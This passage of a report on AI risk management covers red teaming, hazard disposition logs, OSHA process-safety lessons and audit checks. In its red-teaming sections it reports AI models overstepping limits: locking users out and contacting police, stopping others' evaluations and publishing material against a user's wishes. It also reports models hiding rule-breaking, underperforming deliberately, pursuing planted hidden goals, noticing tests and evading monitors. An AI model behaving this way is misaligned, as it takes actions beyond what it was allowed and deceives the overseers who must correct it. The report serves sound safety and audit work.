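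Leading questions, which are sometimes deliberate, do similar damage. "How confident are you that our safeguards would prevent this?" encourages experts to offer reassurance, while "How could this get past our safeguards?" encourages them to list weaknesses. A number in the briefing can also influence experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues had experts review their finished estimates, and worry that the reviewers may have stayed too close to those numbers.

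An auditor should read the questions exactly as the experts received them and check that the experts had room to comment. In *Policy relevant results from an expert elicitation*, a study of chemicals called phthalates, experts complained that one set of questions was hard to interpret and didn't let them explain their answers. A trial run can catch such problems. The MIT team asked six people to think aloud as they completed its survey, and then raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion.

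False consensus is harder to spot. Estimates may converge between rounds because people have learned something, or because they are tired of disagreeing with the group. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's comparisons, personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after reading the feedback. But the same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points, down from 4.8. The agreement within each panel therefore made the answers look much more certain than they were. It is also a reason to doubt that personas count as diverse participants.

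An auditor can compare the first and last rounds and look for the reason behind each large change. If the developer's third expert had moved from 30% to 6% before anyone examined the summary program, the new figure would reflect social pressure more than evidence. Dropouts can also shift the results without new evidence if the people who disagree leave. There is no sign that this happened in the MIT study, where 58 experts didn't finish, but a company can check for it by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

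The organiser can also produce agreement, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing experts who already agree, since people tend to invite colleagues they know and respect. For *Towards a Planetary Health Impact Assessment Framework*, researchers looked for experts outside their own network by searching the author lists of important publications. A company could do the same and also invite someone who has publicly criticised its plans. If the critic's private estimate matches everyone else's, the agreement is much stronger evidence.

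## Open-ended red teaming as a source of new register entries

In open-ended red teaming, people observe the system itself, so they can notice a strange behaviour before anyone has a theory about it. Pre-mortems, horizon scans, workshops and expert panels depend instead on what people have imagined or read about.

### Testing for a listed danger and exploring for an unlisted one

Most red teaming starts from a list of known hazards. For example, a tester who checks whether a model will help someone build a weapon knows what failure would look like and can count how often it happens. In open-ended red teaming, the tester has to notice that something is odd before asking whether it is dangerous.

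In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft make a similar distinction. Safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, measure kinds of harm that people have already defined. When a model gains a new ability, Microsoft's red team explores what could go wrong, helps define new categories of harm and builds tests for them.

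Researchers have mostly started red teaming with a type of risk already chosen. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) classified 104 papers by the type of risk they studied. Only two papers didn't start from a type of risk, on the view that testers might have to define the problems from scratch.

### Setting up the exploration

According to Feffer and colleagues, specific instructions push testers towards problems the organiser has already thought of, but vague ones can produce findings with little bearing on real use. Vague instructions don't guarantee variety either. Some testers with limited time kept probing the same kind of risk because it was an easy way to get harmful answers. Paying testers for each failure they find would presumably make this worse.

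A reasonable solution is to specify the system and the setting but leave the harm open. The invented developer tells its testers: "Give these agents a week of ordinary work on a copy of our infrastructure. Report anything you would not have predicted, even if it did no harm." The brief includes ordinary work because unattended agents can cause damage without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise play both attackers and ordinary users who run into failures by accident. Their advice to start from possible harms and work backward is better suited to known dangers.

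Testers need enough time to get past the easy results. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies kept testing for six or seven months before release. Before launching its Claude 4 models in 2025, Anthropic asked employees to explore them for at least an hour each. They filed more than 100 formal issues, but none raised a major new concern about the models' alignment (whether the models act as their developer intends). Anthropic called this "weak assurance". That seems right, because an hour is too short to see how an agent behaves on a task that takes all day.

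Testers also need access to the whole system, since a weakness in a model may not matter in the finished product, and the product may have weaknesses the model alone doesn't. The invented developer gives them dozens of agents with realistic permissions and logs of each agent's actions. Someone testing one agent in a chat window would never see two agents edit the same file.

Campos and colleagues recommend using both employees and outsiders, and want companies to promise not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings. Because of conflicting interests, employees may never recommend blocking a release, as Feffer and colleagues point out. Outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to make it happen.

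A report form that opens with a menu of risk categories would have the same drawback as the fixed headings in an incident database. It is better to ask first what the tester expected, what happened instead and why that was surprising, and to ask for the category last, with "none of these" as an option. Anthropic did something similar in its automated tests of Claude 4, where an AI judge scored each conversation on ten scales, including how bizarre the model's behaviour was.

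### From an odd result to a register entry

Campos and colleagues suggest triaging red-team findings in several stages, each more thorough than the last, so that the company does the most intensive analysis only on findings that look significant.

The invented developer's red team adds 15 candidate hazards. One came from an incident in which two agents reversed each other's change to a settings file 46 times in one night, because one agent's task needed a long time limit and the other's needed a short one. Neither agent broke a rule, and both reported success.

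| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Observation | The tester reports the reversals under "none of these". |
| Triage | A reviewer sees that the time limit is trivial but that agents can also edit security settings, and keeps the report open. |
| Confirmation | The team repeats the test with other tasks. Agents fight over a setting in 7 of 20 runs. |
| Cause diagram | A fishbone diagram groups the causes. Each agent has to make its own tests pass, the change log doesn't record reasons, both agents may edit the file, and alarms sound only when a change fails. |
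| Risk model | One agent closes outside access to a customer database, and another reopens it to finish a job. The daily security check happens to run while access is closed. An intruder gets in while it is open. |
| Draft entry | "Agents with conflicting tasks repeatedly undo each other's changes, including changes to security settings, without setting off an alarm." |

Campos and colleagues want risk models to have separate, measurable steps. Suppose the developer's staff estimate a 50% chance that agents will fight over a security setting within a year. If that happens, they estimate a 40% chance that nobody notices for a day, and then a 5% chance that an intruder reaches the data. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 1%. The company could require a person to approve any change that reverses a recent one. If that cut the chance of nobody noticing to 2%, the total would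 fall to 0.05%.

These numbers are guesses, but they show which step a control would affect. They also provide the risk levels before and after controls, which are two fields in the register that Campos and colleagues propose. Each entry also needs an action plan and two kinds of indicator. Here, one indicator could be the number of settings that agents reverse more than once a day, and the other could be the share of those reversals that a person reviewed.

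A finding can get lost in triage. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes AI monitors that check the company's internal use of the model for worrying actions. For one monitor, a second stage discards 95% of the flags, and researchers see about 30 summaries a week. The monitors flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it focused on high-risk pathways, which are routes to catastrophe that the company had already described.

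Anthropic also writes that its staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. This is a sensible way to prioritize, but it would exclude many unprecedented hazards because nobody has yet worked out how they could lead to one. A company could reserve some triage time for reports chosen only because they are strange.

An auditor could also test the triage by planting reports that look trivial but point to something serious. Anthropic ran a similar test when it slipped five records from a red-teaming exercise into a day's worth of ordinary ones, and the second stage picked out four.

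Attempts to confirm a report can also mislead, because failing to reproduce a rare behaviour is only weak evidence against it, as is a clean incident record. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. At exactly 0.01%, a tester who tried 300 times would have only about a 3% chance of seeing an attempt, but a fleet of agents producing 10,000 outputs a day would average one attempt a day. If the logs show that a reported behaviour happened, the team should therefore keep the report open even if it can't reproduce the behaviour.

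### When only the engineers see the report

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't present this as a problem, and the division is sensible because the product engineers know the product best. But those engineers will naturally fix what the red team's report describes.

In the invented example, an engineer could give the two tasks separate time limits and close the ticket that afternoon. The agents would stop competing for that file but could still compete for access to the customer database. Nobody would be responsible for the wider hazard or revise the risk model, and the next team to deploy agents would have no warning. The fix would also remove the one symptom that might have led someone else to the problem.

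Frameworks do little to prevent this, since Stelling and colleagues found none that commits to feeding red-team findings into risk models. A simple remedy is to send each report to the engineers and the register's maintainer at the same time, so that the candidate hazard can stay open in the register after the engineers close their ticket.

### Hazards found by exploring

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft test prompted by concern that the latest models might be more persuasive than existing chatbots. The team combined a model with ordinary speech software to make a system that could try to scam people in spoken conversation without a human operator. This was a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how many people would fall for such a scam. Meta's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, now covers this kind of harm. It lists widespread economic damage from large-scale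 fraud and scams, though there is no sign that Meta got the idea from Microsoft.

Anthropic found a less obvious hazard in Claude Opus 4. In simulated workplaces where users were committing serious wrongdoing, the model frequently took drastic action if it had suitable tools and instructions to take initiative. This included locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement. Earlier models had done this too, though less readily. Anthropic was concerned that an agent with incomplete or misleading information could accuse innocent people.

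In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot risk report on catastrophic harm from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4, which METR reviewed. Its scope includes drastic action against users if the result could be catastrophic. An agent that wrongly reports a customer to the police would do serious harm, but far less than a catastrophe, so a developer would need a separate register entry for it.

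The most instructive case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected customers in April 2026. Anthropic reports that when a researcher asked an earlier version to stop one evaluation, it stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it published internal technical material against a user's wishes. In rare cases, earlier versions tried to hide that they had broken rules. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions.

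Anthropic kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen sets of tests, including some improvised red teaming. They found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviours appeared only later, in monitored everyday work.

Anthropic gives several reasons. Its automated tester had difficulty imitating very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare to show up in a small sample. Limiting access to a small group reduced the variety of tasks, and the short access period encouraged people to look for blatant failures. These are good reasons for the invented developer to spend a week on ordinary work and to keep monitoring the agents after they start.

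This time the findings clearly reached a risk report. Anthropic treated the reckless actions as the "one important exception" to its finding that the model showed no tendencies that would significantly raise the risks under study, and considered them again when assessing particular pathways to harm. The company also changed the model's training and urged customers not to use the model where a reckless action could do hard-to-reverse damage. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* maps the findings onto the institute's framework for monitoring loss of control.

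*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the incidents in Anthropic's August report. One of them, in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, is even closer to what the invented developer plans. Another developer can therefore no longer call that hazard unprecedented.

### Exploration by AI auditing agents

Companies increasingly use AI agents to explore other models, because people can't hold enough conversations to find rare behaviours. For Claude 4, Anthropic wrote 207 starting instructions and had an agent pursue each one in conversation with the model. Some of the instructions were loose, such as asking two AI systems to talk freely. Most conversations ran to 32 turns. When Anthropic extended some to 100, the models tended to drift into expressing spirituality and gratitude, which nobody had been looking for. This behaviour didn't fit any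 category of danger, so Anthropic discussed it in its assessment of the models' welfare.

To measure how much such agents miss, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether the agent finds it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. According to Anthropic, one of the three behaviours it missed was a form of deliberate underperformance on research that could be mistaken for ordinary weakness. The agent also produced many transcripts that a person had to review, so automated exploration moves much of the work to triage.

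A second agent investigated a single model in depth to uncover a hidden goal. It succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it fixated on its early ideas. Anthropic raised the success rate to 42% by running many copies and combining their findings. If the copies' mistakes were independent, ten attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

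These success rates may not carry over to other models. *AuditBench* (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models, using different training methods, and made some of the models more resistant to disclosing them. The usefulness of an agent's tools depended heavily on how the model was trained. Somebody also had to think of each planted behaviour, so a good score is only indirect evidence that an agent would notice something new.

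The failure most relevant to the invented developer occurred in Anthropic's latest test of its own audit. Staff trained a model that would introduce flaws into code only after it had worked in several sessions that shared a memory file. The audit didn't detect this behavior, but Anthropic's monitoring of the model in use did. The audit had succeeded in all three earlier exercises. Agents that leave notes for one another could develop problems that would never appear in short, separate conversations.

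Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common. In about 29% of conversations in its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found evidence that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Records of real work largely avoid this problem, though they are less varied than deliberate attempts to cause trouble.

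### Is it security theatre?

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. They reviewed six exercises, mostly by AI companies. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six, but no company withheld its model as a result. Examples of the findings were published for only half of the exercises, and companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had dealt with the risks.

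This doesn't prove the exercises were theatre, since a company can fix a problem and then reasonably release the model. Feffer and colleagues also found that red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They objected mainly to the claims people made for red teaming. They proposed questions for organisers, several of which would suit an auditor, such as what would count as success, who receives the report and who is responsible for the fixes.

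Some of the criticism still applies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the practice still focuses narrowly on technical flaws in models, although red teaming began as a broader exercise in questioning plans. The invented developer could pass a test limited to such flaws and never learn that its agents undo one another's work.

Disclosure has improved, at least at Anthropic. The company has published what its 24-hour test missed, which few organisations would do if they only wanted to look safe, and it plans to repeat the test with more realistic tasks. It also gave a METR employee three weeks to attack its monitoring system. Anthropic reports that the exercise found several new weaknesses, some of which it has since patched, and that none was as severe as those it already knew about. The public can't check that comparison because the company removed the details of the known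 weaknesses to stop future models from learning about them. Its technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the full version, and Anthropic asks the reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate.

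## Recording what became of each candidate hazard

The five exercises leave the invented developer with 60 candidate hazards. A *disposition log* records what the company decided to do about each one, who decided it, when and why. To keep their survey of open problems in AI risk management manageable, Ziosi and colleagues leave out recording and reporting. The American chemical industry is a better place to look for an example, because it has worked under a detailed legal rule on the subject since 1992.

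### What goes into the log

Each candidate gets its own row with eight fields: the original wording, the exercise and its date, the person who raised it (or a code for that person), the decision, the reason, the person who decided, the version of the register that changed as a result, and a review date.

Someone who attended none of the exercises should be able to check the row. It should therefore name the person who made the decision, such as the head of security, rather than "the risk committee", so that an auditor can ask what that person had read before rejecting a hazard. The version number lets a reader compare the register before and after the decision. Without it, the reader couldn't tell whether "entry updated" meant a change of substance or a corrected typo.

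The decision is to add a new entry, change an existing one, mark the candidate as already covered, or reject it. A candidate that nobody has decided on stays open, with a deadline.

Two candidates that describe much the same hazard should keep separate rows in the log. The developer's pre-mortem revealed that staff would be afraid to switch the agents off, and nobody in its workshop knew who was allowed to. Both may end up in one register entry, but merging them in the log would hide the fact that two exercises had pointed to the same weakness.

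People should add to the log and never overwrite it. A decider who has second thoughts should record them on a new line with a new date. The developer can keep the log in the version control system it already uses for its code, which saves every past version.

### The rule for chemical plants

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, requires plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to study the hazards of each process, using methods such as HAZOP or what-if questions. Under its rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), the employer must promptly address the study team's findings, resolve the team's recommendations in a timely manner and document how it resolved them. The employer must also write a schedule for any action, tell the workers affected and keep the documented resolutions for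 the life of the process. A new plant can't start up until the employer has "resolved or implemented" the recommendations.

A company can resolve a recommendation by accepting it, accepting it with changes, or rejecting it, according to the Louisiana Law Blog, which cites OSHA's 1992 explanation of the rule. Implementing the recommendation is a separate step, so a company could resolve every recommendation without making any of the recommended changes.

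OSHA limited the third option in instructions to its inspectors, *29 CFR 1910.119, Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1994). An employer could decline a recommendation only if it could document, with adequate evidence, that at least one of four grounds applied. The employer also had to tell the team and resolve any recommendations the team made in reply.

These grounds apply to recommendations, whereas a disposition log deals with hazards, so an AI developer would have to adapt them:

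| OSHA's ground for declining a recommendation | How far it works for a candidate hazard |
|---|---|
| The analysis behind it contains material factual errors. | A good reason to reject a candidate, if someone has checked the facts |
| It isn't necessary to protect the health and safety of employees or contractors' employees. | Usable only if the company also considers customers and anyone else its agents could harm |
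| An alternative measure would give enough protection. | Usually a reason to mark the candidate "already covered" and name the measure |
| It is infeasible. | No reason at all, since a hazard that nobody knows how to control belongs in the register |

OSHA's list does not include "unlikely", although an employer might argue that a very unlikely accident makes a precaution unnecessary. Low likelihood is probably the most tempting reason to reject an unprecedented hazard, and sometimes it will be correct. But the log should then include the basis for the estimate, and "this has never happened" isn't enough.

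A new directive replaced the 1994 instructions in January 2024. According to AIHA's *OSHA Updates Enforcement Document for Process Safety Management Standard* (2024), the directive outlines existing OSHA policies as questions and answers and is not a regulation. A developer should use the four grounds as a model for its own procedure and not cite them as current law.

### A recommendation marked "Complete"

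The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, describes how such records can go wrong in *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016). The Louisiana plant had two reboilers, heat exchangers that supply heat to a distillation column. In 2001 its owner, Williams, installed valves so that it could run one reboiler and keep the other clean on standby. Closing the valves also cut the standby reboiler off from the relief valve that would let excess pressure escape.

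A hazard study team noticed the problem in 2006 and recommended that Williams consider locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. Williams marked the recommendation "Complete" in its tracking system in January 2010, but workers had locked open a valve only on the reboiler that was running.

The study's facilitator mistakenly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time, which the CSB thinks probably contributed. People who knew that only one ran at a time would have found it odd to lock open a valve on the idle one.

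After that, people trusted the record. In 2008 an outside engineer independently found that the reboilers lacked protection and emailed Williams about it. Williams created no new action item because it expected the locks from the 2006 recommendation to deal with the hazard. The next hazard study, in 2011, listed locks on both reboilers as existing safeguards and rated a dangerous build-up of pressure "improbable", but nobody went to look at the valves. In May 2012 the employee who kept the engineering drawings wrote in an email that only the reboiler in service was supposed to have a lock. That information went onto a drawing but not into the tracking system, where another employee also marked the 2011 team's recommendation to update the drawing "Complete".

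On 13 June 2013, a supervisor investigating a fall in water flow probably opened the hot-water valves on the standby reboiler. Liquid propane had collected inside the reboiler and had no outlet as it warmed and expanded. The reboiler exploded about three minutes later. Two workers died and 167 people reported injuries.

The CSB investigates accidents, so its cases can't show how often such records are wrong at plants that haven't had one. But Geismar wasn't the only case. At a plant owned by the chemical company TPC, a 2016 hazard study recommended flushing the pipes on idle equipment every month. TPC never did this, and the CSB found that flushing could have helped clear the material from a pipe that later ruptured. After a 2007 fire at Valero's McKee refinery in Texas, investigators found that the refinery had not properly implemented important recommendations from earlier studies, according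 to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*.

Williams marked a hazard "already covered" in 2008. This is the most comfortable of the four decisions, because the register doesn't change and nobody has to tell a colleague that the hazard isn't real. A developer should allow this decision only if the log names the register entry and the control that covers the hazard, and someone has confirmed that the control exists. The same check should apply to new controls, so the log needs a ninth field for who checked the control, or the fact behind a rejection, and how they did so.

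The 2008 warning also came from a separate engineering analysis. OSHA has said that employers can log findings from studies of where equipment and buildings stand separately from those of the main hazard study, according to SAFTENG's *Do recommendations from the facility siting study report need to be included*. An AI developer that runs five kinds of exercise would still do better with a single log, since otherwise each team may assume that another team's list covers a hazard.

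The CSB is stricter about its own recommendations, which it closes only by a Board vote. Its status "Closed - Acceptable Action" means that the recipient has finished and that the action meets the Board's objectives. Even so, the Board closed the Valero recommendations in 2014 based on reports from the company and the union, and its summary mentions no inspection. A developer can do better with little effort by having an engineer try to do what the control is supposed to prevent.

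### What happened to the 60 candidates

The invented developer finishes its log before the agents start work:

| Exercise | Candidates | New entries | Changes to existing entries | Already covered or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | 22 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Horizon scan | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Scenario workshop | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Expert panel | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Red teaming | 15 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
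| **Total** | **60** | **9** | **12** | **39** |

Of the 39 candidates in the last column, 24 were already covered and 15 were rejected. The other 21 candidates, 35% of the total, each led to a change in the register.

The panel produced no new entries, but it added a second cause, a summary program that restates guesses as facts, to the entry on false notes that the pre-mortem had created. Anyone who judged the exercises by new entries alone would miss this, and might cancel the panel next year.

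Here are two complete rows, one for a hazard that the developer accepted and one for a hazard that it rejected:

| Field | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | "Two agents reversed each other's change to a settings file 46 times in one night. Both reported success." | "Agents wiped the activity logs to free up disk space." |
| Exercise and date | Red teaming, 3 February | Pre-mortem, 12 January |
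| Raised by | RT-04 | PM-06 |
| Decision | New entry: "Agents with conflicting tasks repeatedly undo each other's changes, including changes to security settings, without setting off an alarm." | Rejected |
| Reason | It happened again in 7 of 20 test runs. Existing entries cover only changes that fail, and these succeed. | Agents can't delete these logs, which sit on a separate system with its own list of permissions. |
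| Decided by | Head of security, 16 February | Head of security, 16 February |
| Register version changed | Version 8 | None |
| Look again | 16 May, or sooner if agents gain new permissions | 16 August, or sooner if the logs move or agents gain access to that system |
| Checked by | An engineer tried on 2 March to reverse a recent change without a person's approval. The system refused. | An engineer tried on 10 February to delete a log from an agent's account. The system refused. |

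The first draft of the rejection gave a shorter reason, "Agents have no access to the logs." A colleague who had read the whole hazard log objected because the workshop had found that agents could edit their own access settings in the shared code. If the log system had relied on those settings, an agent could have given itself permission to delete the logs. The log system didn't rely on them, so the rejection stood, and the reason now includes that fact.

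Recording rejections matters as much as recording acceptances, partly because rejections leave no other trace. A reader can find an accepted hazard in the register and see its owner, rating and controls. If the company rejects a hazard and keeps no log, a reader can't tell whether anyone considered it. Pressure to launch is also most likely to affect decisions to reject, since every accepted hazard may mean more work before the agents can start. An auditor can test the reasons for a rejection only if someone wrote them down.

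A sound rejection can also go out of date. The developer might move its activity logs to cheaper storage in July, and the engineer who arranges the move may never have heard of the pre-mortem but can still search the hazard log. The hazard log also shows when people keep raising the same rejected hazard. If three people do so in different exercises, the company should reconsider the hazard even if the original reason for rejecting it still looks good.

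OSHA requires chemical plants to update their hazard studies at least every five years. An AI developer should also review the candidate hazards it rejected whenever it adopts a new model.

### Lawsuits and frank speech

A good disposition log is also a list of dangers that the company knew about. If the agents destroy customers' data, the customers' lawyers will ask for the log, and a rejected candidate that describes the accident would badly hurt the company's defence. Employees who realise this may write less, and a cautious lawyer might advise the company to keep no log.

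That advice could easily backfire, because the damaging evidence often exists anyway. Williams had the outside engineer's email whether or not it opened an action item. Without a log, a company would still have its emails but no record that it had considered and tested the warning. The rejection in the table might help a company in court, but an entry reading only "rejected, unlikely" would not.

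A company should ask people to write the reasons in measured language but leave the original wording as it is.

Codes such as PM-06 give the writer some protection. Someone outside the project, perhaps in internal audit, keeps the list that matches codes to names. That person can pass on questions and tell the writer about a rejection so the writer can respond. As with unsigned slips, colleagues may still recognise the writer. Codes also protect the writer less in a lawsuit than from an annoyed manager, because a court could order the company to produce the list.

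Some companies run sensitive reviews through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep the records out of court. In the United States, privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A developer would need a hazard log to run its agents safely even if it weren't seeking legal advice, so copying in a lawyer is unlikely to make the log privileged. Even if the log were privileged, showing it to an outside auditor could forfeit the protection, and withholding it from the auditor would defeat much of its purpose. It is more sensible to put legal advice about a hazard in a separate memo and keep the facts, the decision and the reason for it in the log.

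Congress has given accident investigators stronger protection by barring the use of the US Chemical Safety Board's conclusions, findings or recommendations as evidence in a suit for damages. This covers the Board's work but not a company's own records, so even a chemical plant couldn't use it to keep its hazard log out of court.

OSHA's rule encourages openness by giving employees and their representatives access to the hazard studies and other information it requires. Teams at chemical plants still write down awkward findings, as the team at Geismar did in 2006, but nobody knows how many others they leave unrecorded.

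## Testing whether an exercise changed the register

A disposition log can be complete even if the exercise made no difference. Someone may have filled in every row after management set the launch date, choosing reasons that required no change to the register. The auditor has to find out whether the results could have changed anything.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted. They see it in past accidents and in everyday safety work. A good way to guard against it is to ask whether an activity's result could have changed a sensible person's mind. If it couldn't, the activity is worthless as evidence, however much work went into it.

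Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious hazard is missing from the register, and that a real search would find a missing hazard 60% of the time. If a real search finds nothing, the chance that one is missing falls to (0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. A ritual exercise would find nothing whether or not a hazard was missing, so the chance should stay at 50%. A board that reads "no new hazards" will probably feel equally reassured after either exercise.

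### Real exercises that change nothing

The invented developer rejected the hazard about deleted activity logs after an engineer tried and failed to delete one. The register didn't change, but it would have if the deletion had worked, whereas no result of a ritual exercise could change the register.

An auditor can't observe what would have happened without the exercise, but can look at the circumstances. The launch decision should still have been open when the exercise took place, and the results should have gone to someone who could delay the launch or add an entry to the register. It also helps if someone wrote down beforehand what kind of finding would matter.

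A long run of exercises that changed nothing in the company's register is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't prove that they were rituals. If each real exercise has a 50% chance of changing the register, eight in a row would change nothing only about 0.4% of the time. With a mature register, the chance per exercise might be 20%, and eight in a row would change nothing about 17% of the time.

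A changed register does not prove that an exercise was real, because a company that knows its auditor counts new entries can easily add a few harmless ones. The auditor should ask what each entry led to, such as a new control, extra work or a delay. An entry that led to nothing of this kind is weak evidence of a real exercise.

### Following candidates forward

In forward tracing, the auditor picks items from the exercise record and follows them into the register. The auditor should start from the rawest record available, such as the slips, recordings or test logs, because the disposition log won't show whether someone left an awkward hazard out of it.

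After a real exercise, the auditor can trace the awkward items as easily as the convenient ones, and the reasons for rejecting hazards are specific to each hazard. The reasons given in a ritual exercise tend to be short and interchangeable, such as "Low likelihood, existing controls adequate", which would fit almost any hazard.

The invented developer's head of security decided on both of the hazards described in full, the fight over settings and the deleted logs, on 16 February. The engineer had tried to delete a log six days earlier, so somebody had done the work before the decision, even though deciding on both in one day might look hurried. The system that stores the logs should also have its own record of the refused attempt, which the auditor can check without relying on the engineer.

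An organiser can most easily game forward tracing by discarding a few slips from the raw record, or merging an awkward hazard into a bland one, before the auditor arrives. The facilitator can make this harder by sending internal audit a copy of everything on the day of the session.

### How many rows to check

Following a row properly takes time because the auditor may have to interview the person who made the decision or repeat a technical check. If the log is long, the auditor can reasonably check a random sample of rows.

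Suppose 10% of the rows in a very large log are faulty. The chance that a sample of *n* rows contains none of them is 0.9^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 29. An auditor who checks 29 rows and finds no fault can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the rows are faulty.

A short log needs a smaller sample. In the invented developer's log of 60 rows, 10% would be six faulty rows. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* rows from *a*, the chance that a sample of 23 misses all six is

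C(54, 23)/C(60, 23) = 4.6%.

With 22 rows the chance would be 5.5%, so 23 is the smallest sample that suffices.

The calculation works only if the auditor chooses the rows at random and decides in advance what counts as a fault. A row could reasonably count as faulty if the raw record doesn't support its wording, its reason is false, or its check never took place. Checking 23 rows is enough only if none of them is faulty. An auditor who wants to tolerate one faulty row and still reach the same conclusion would need to plan from the start to check 34.

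A random sample spreads the auditor's effort evenly across all 60 candidates, but pressure to launch mainly affects the 39 that the developer rejected or marked as already covered. The auditor would have to check 20 of those to be 95% confident that fewer than 10% are faulty. Checking all 21 candidates that changed the register as well would bring the total to 41, so it would probably be simpler to check all 60.

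### Tracing entries back and comparing dates

Backward tracing starts with a register entry and looks for its origin. An entry from a real exercise usually starts as a scribbled slip or an odd test result and goes through a draft or two before reaching its final wording. If the claimed origin is false, the raw record may not mention the hazard, or it may contain the register's exact wording, which suggests that someone copied the entry into the minutes.

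An organiser can game this test by asking a friendly participant to raise a hazard that the company has already decided to accept. The minutes will be accurate, and the trace will lead to a real remark in the meeting. To catch this, the auditor has to look for versions of the entry dated before the meeting.

In the invented example, the auditor traces all nine new entries and searches the register's version history for earlier drafts. A draft dated 8 January contains three of the nine in nearly their final wording. The disposition log lists the scenario workshop, held later that month, as the source of one, and the red teaming, which reported in February, as the source of the other two. Someone had therefore drafted all three before the exercises that were supposed to have produced them.

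This may have happened innocently if the head of security already suspected these hazards and the testers found them independently. The auditor should check the testers' raw notes. If they describe the behaviour, the log should credit the red teaming with confirming the hazard. If they don't, someone invented the origin, and the auditor should distrust the other rows that person filled in. Anyone could find the draft in the version history, which is slightly reassuring, since someone cheating carefully would have hidden it.

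Either way, at most six new entries can be credited to the exercises. The number of candidates that changed the register falls from 21 to 18, or from 35% to 30% of the total.

A random sample of 23 rows would miss all three faulty rows nearly a quarter of the time, because they make up only 5% of the log. The auditor could then truthfully report 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the rows were faulty, even though a third of the new entries had false or doubtful origins. With only nine new entries, an auditor should check every one.

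The dates of changes need checking too. Version control software commonly records whatever date the writer's computer supplies, so a writer can backdate a change. The server's own record of when the change arrived is harder to alter, especially if people outside the project run the server. Altered records are also a concern in financial auditing. Whitehouse (2016) reported that the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the United States, had warned auditors that improperly altering their own files in connection with an inspection broke its rules and could bring severe penalties.

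A company can also game the comparison by keeping early drafts out of the system until the session is over. The version history will then make it look as if the session produced the entry, although a polished entry that appears an hour after the meeting with no rough version before it may be a warning sign. The auditor should therefore search messages and slides for earlier drafts too, but this won't find drafts that nobody saved.

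### Minutes that cost nothing to write

Detailed minutes used to be reasonable evidence that a meeting took place, because inventing several pages of plausible discussion was tedious. Language models can now write such minutes in seconds, with disagreements and spelling mistakes included on request.

*Delve* (Deepdelver, 2026) makes anonymous allegations about the templates supplied by a startup whose software helps companies obtain security certifications. It alleges that customers could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and could complete a risk assessment by adopting ten default risks. *The Delve Scandal* (Sherry) reports the company's reply that its templates were "starting points only" and that customers were responsible for reviewing and finalising them. Some people have speculated that the anonymous author has ties to a competitor. But one customer,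 Wispr Flow, began an internal audit after the allegations and found gaps between its policies and what it had implemented.

Deepdelver's case rests partly on comparing leaked audit reports and finding the same wording in all of them. The company answered that some overlap is normal when customers adopt a standard set of controls. An auditor can catch lazy copying this way, but the comparison would fail if a language model wrote different minutes for every meeting.

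Many real meetings now have an AI note-taker, and its summary may be more complete than a tired colleague's, so minutes aren't suspicious just because an AI wrote them. But a summary can drop doubts and qualifications, as the invented developer's nightly program does to the agents' notes, so the company should also keep the recording or transcript. The auditor should use the minutes to decide what to check and give them little weight on their own.

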